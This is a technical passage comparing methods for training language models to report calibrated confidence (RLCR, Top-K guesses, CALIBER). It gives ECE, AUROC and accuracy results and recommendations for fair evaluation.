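The main experiment used 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Damani and colleagues removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed to answer each question, to expose the model to different degrees of uncertainty. The other six datasets covered trivia, hard facts, common sense, graduate science and mathematics. Each cell gives the result on HotpotQA, then the average over the other six.

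| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% / 53.3% | 0.53 / 0.40 | 0.54 / 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.37 / 0.46 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| Same model, confidence from a second language model | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.07 / 0.24 | 0.66 / 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% / 56.2% | 0.03 / 0.21 | 0.69 / 0.68 |

RLCR improved both calibration and discrimination, with almost no loss of accuracy on HotpotQA. The model rewarded only for correctness stated close to 100% confidence nearly every time. Temperature scaling could have lowered that confidence, but RLCR also raised the AUROC above chance, which temperature scaling could not have done.

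Outside the training domain, the averages hide large calibration errors in both directions. On SimpleQA, the RLCR model was right 12% of the time and had an ECE of 0.34, so it was overconfident. On CommonsenseQA, it was right 91% of the time and had an ECE of 0.30, so its confidence must have been far too low. The original model's ECE on CommonsenseQA was 0.00.

Using the model's accuracy on each dataset as its confidence in every answer there would give an average Brier score of about 0.17 across the six datasets, better than the 0.21 for RLCR. Labelled questions from the right domain, which can be used to estimate that accuracy, therefore remain valuable after calibration training. A correction fitted on top of RLCR could do better than either, because the RLCR scores also separate right answers from wrong ones.

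A parallel experiment on mathematics was less favourable to RLCR. In the training domain, RLCR had the same ECE as the second language model (0.10) but a lower AUROC (0.67 against 0.78). On five other datasets, RLCR did better on both ECE (0.25 against 0.33) and AUROC (0.60 against 0.55).

Damani and colleagues also separated the effect of the reward from the effect of reasoning about uncertainty. They told the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, and told the RLCR model to skip that analysis.

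| Training reward | ECE without analysis | ECE with analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.37 / 0.46 | 0.34 / 0.39 |
| RLCR | 0.09 / 0.26 | 0.03 / 0.21 |

The reward accounted for most of the improvement, but the analysis helped both models on HotpotQA and the other datasets. The analysis lengthened the RLCR model's responses to HotpotQA questions from 113 tokens to 249. Its benefit for this model may be somewhat overstated, because the model had always written an analysis during training.

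### Top-K after training

In theory, a model that has fully learned to maximise this reward states the true probability whatever the prompt. Real training falls short of that, so the prompt can still matter. Wang, Ma and Liu trained three small models with the RLCR reward, using a single guess, two guesses, or a full distribution of probabilities that sum to 1. The models reasoned step by step in every case.

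| Model and question type | ECE (one / two / distribution) | AUROC (one / two / distribution) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, multiple choice | 0.308 / 0.340 / 0.290 | 0.600 / 0.579 / 0.602 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, open | 0.299 / 0.206 / 0.094 | 0.678 / 0.709 / 0.715 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | 0.318 / 0.261 / 0.180 | 0.624 / 0.699 / 0.705 |
| Qwen3-4B, open | 0.254 / 0.153 / 0.093 | 0.742 / 0.752 / 0.748 |
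| Qwen3-8B, multiple choice | 0.276 / 0.200 / 0.152 | 0.672 / 0.667 / 0.680 |
| Qwen3-8B, open | 0.232 / 0.137 / 0.078 | 0.718 / 0.717 / 0.725 |

In five of the six rows, two guesses gave a lower ECE than a single guess, and the distribution gave the lowest ECE in all six. For Qwen3-4B, training increased the benefit of a second guess. The second guess lowered ECE by 0.032 on multiple-choice questions and 0.060 on open ones before training, and by 0.057 and 0.101 after. It also raised AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.075 after training, but not before.

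Wang, Ma and Liu think the distribution prompt gives training a better starting point and that a model has difficulty finding the best way to reason about confidence through reinforcement learning alone. They lacked the resources to test whether larger models would find it without the prompt.

Training also removed most of the harm from asking for lists of guesses on olympiad problems. Qwen3-4B's accuracy with two guesses rose from 68.4% to 72.9%, close to the trained single-guess version's 73.7%. Its ECE fell to 0.201, now lower than the single-guess version's 0.229.

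### Separate targets before and after reasoning

In RLCR, the model states its confidence only after answering. *CALIBER* describes a method of the same name in which the model states its confidence twice. Before reasoning, it states how confident it is that it can solve the question, and after reasoning and answering, how confident it is that its answer is right.

During training, the model attempts each question 32 times. If 24 attempts succeed, the target for confidence before reasoning is 75% in all 32 attempts. The target for confidence after reasoning is 100% in the 24 successful attempts and 0% in the other eight. The reward increases for a right answer and decreases with the squared distance between each confidence and its target.

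Before reasoning, there is no way to tell how a particular attempt will turn out, so a Brier penalty based on individual outcomes would teach the model to state the same success rate, only with more noise. After reasoning, the success rate is the wrong target because it is the same for right and wrong attempts, so training on it wouldn't teach the model to distinguish them.

The researchers trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems, then tested them on other mathematics problems and three unrelated datasets. Every method used the same starting model, data and number of training steps. The table gives ECE, then AUROC, for confidence stated after the answer.

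| Model and dataset | Correctness only | RLCR | CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 0.211 / 0.502 | 0.092 / 0.753 | 0.028 / 0.806 |
| 7B, GPQA | 0.609 / 0.503 | 0.149 / 0.601 | 0.093 / 0.585 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 0.317 / 0.674 | 0.161 / 0.814 | 0.082 / 0.809 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 0.789 / 0.627 | 0.546 / 0.655 | 0.296 / 0.669 |
| 30B, mathematics | 0.162 / 0.528 | 0.029 / 0.807 | 0.022 / 0.797 |
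| 30B, GPQA | 0.400 / 0.503 | 0.130 / 0.618 | 0.025 / 0.731 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 0.418 / 0.509 | 0.144 / 0.808 | 0.111 / 0.857 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 0.942 / 0.506 | 0.437 / 0.670 | 0.399 / 0.673 |

CALIBER had a lower ECE than RLCR in all eight rows and a higher AUROC in five. Its accuracy on mathematics was about one to two points below that of the model trained only for correctness. The in-domain figures are probably a little optimistic for every method, because the researchers used the same mathematics questions to choose which version of each model to report.

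A simpler method, which asks for confidence only after the answer but trains it towards the success rate, often had the best AUROC, reaching 0.868 on TriviaQA with the larger model. AUROC compares answers to different questions, so a score that reflects only how hard each question is can do well even if it can't distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same question. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the argument about targets.

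The researchers swapped the targets to test their pairing. On the three unrelated datasets, swapping gave both models a higher ECE. The larger model's ECE on TriviaQA, for example, was 0.256 instead of 0.111. On mathematics, the smaller model had a slightly lower ECE with swapped targets (0.024 against 0.028). The comparison for the larger model may not be exact, because the only schedule given for the swapped version has 400 warm-up steps, while the larger CALIBER model had 100.

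After reasoning, the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers widened for both models on every dataset. For the smaller model on TriviaQA, average confidence rose from 64% to 81% on questions it went on to answer correctly, but only from 51% to 54% on questions it got wrong. Ordinary CoT prompts had mostly failed to produce such a separation in GPT-3.5.

The confidence stated before reasoning was much less useful in the larger model. On SimpleQA, it averaged about 88% for both right and wrong answers, though the model got only 5% of the questions right. This result fits poorly with the researchers' suggestion that CALIBER may transfer well because the model first estimates whether it can solve the question.

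### Comparing methods fairly

A fair comparison uses the same questions and, where possible, the same answers. Damani and colleagues did this for their separate predictors, which all scored the answers of one model. Keeping the answers the same is harder with Top-K and CoT because both prompts can change them. Researchers can still report accuracy for each prompt and give separate results for the questions on which the chosen answers agree. They should also count questions that a model declines or answers in an unusable format, since leaving these out can make a method look better.

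Comparisons should give each method the same number of model calls, and ideally the same number of tokens, because repeated sampling alone improves confidence estimates. Wang, Ma and Liu compared methods on MMLU-Pro by the number of tokens used, drawing up to 16 responses per question. Weighting each response by a single stated confidence did worse than counting how often each answer appeared. The distribution prompt matched the best Brier score of the strongest competing method with about a sixth of the computation.

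Each method's confidence scores should also be corrected, with every correction fitted on the same labelled questions. Tests on new questions from the same domain and from other domains would show whether the prompt still helps after correction and whether the correction transfers. The correction must be able to lower a confidence of 90% or 100% to below 50%, or the comparison will favour prompts that already produce lower numbers.

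Evaluations should report both calibration and discrimination. One method in the *CALIBER* comparison asked for confidence only before reasoning, and its ECE of 0.023 on mathematics with the larger model was nearly the best. But its AUROC was 0.508, so its confidence was almost useless for finding mistakes.

Wang, Ma and Liu combine Top-K with CoT in experiments that meet several of these conditions. They use the same questions for each prompt and one response per question in the main tests, and report ECE, AUROC and accuracy. But the answers differ between prompts, and the main results use uncorrected confidence. A correction that preserves the order of the scores might remove the differences in ECE, but it could not remove the AUROC gain of almost 0.09 that GPT-4.1 got from giving a second guess on multiple-choice questions.

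To separate the effect of listing several guesses from the effect of reasoning, a study would need to compare four prompts: one guess or several, each with and without reasoning. It would also need to fit the same correction to all four.
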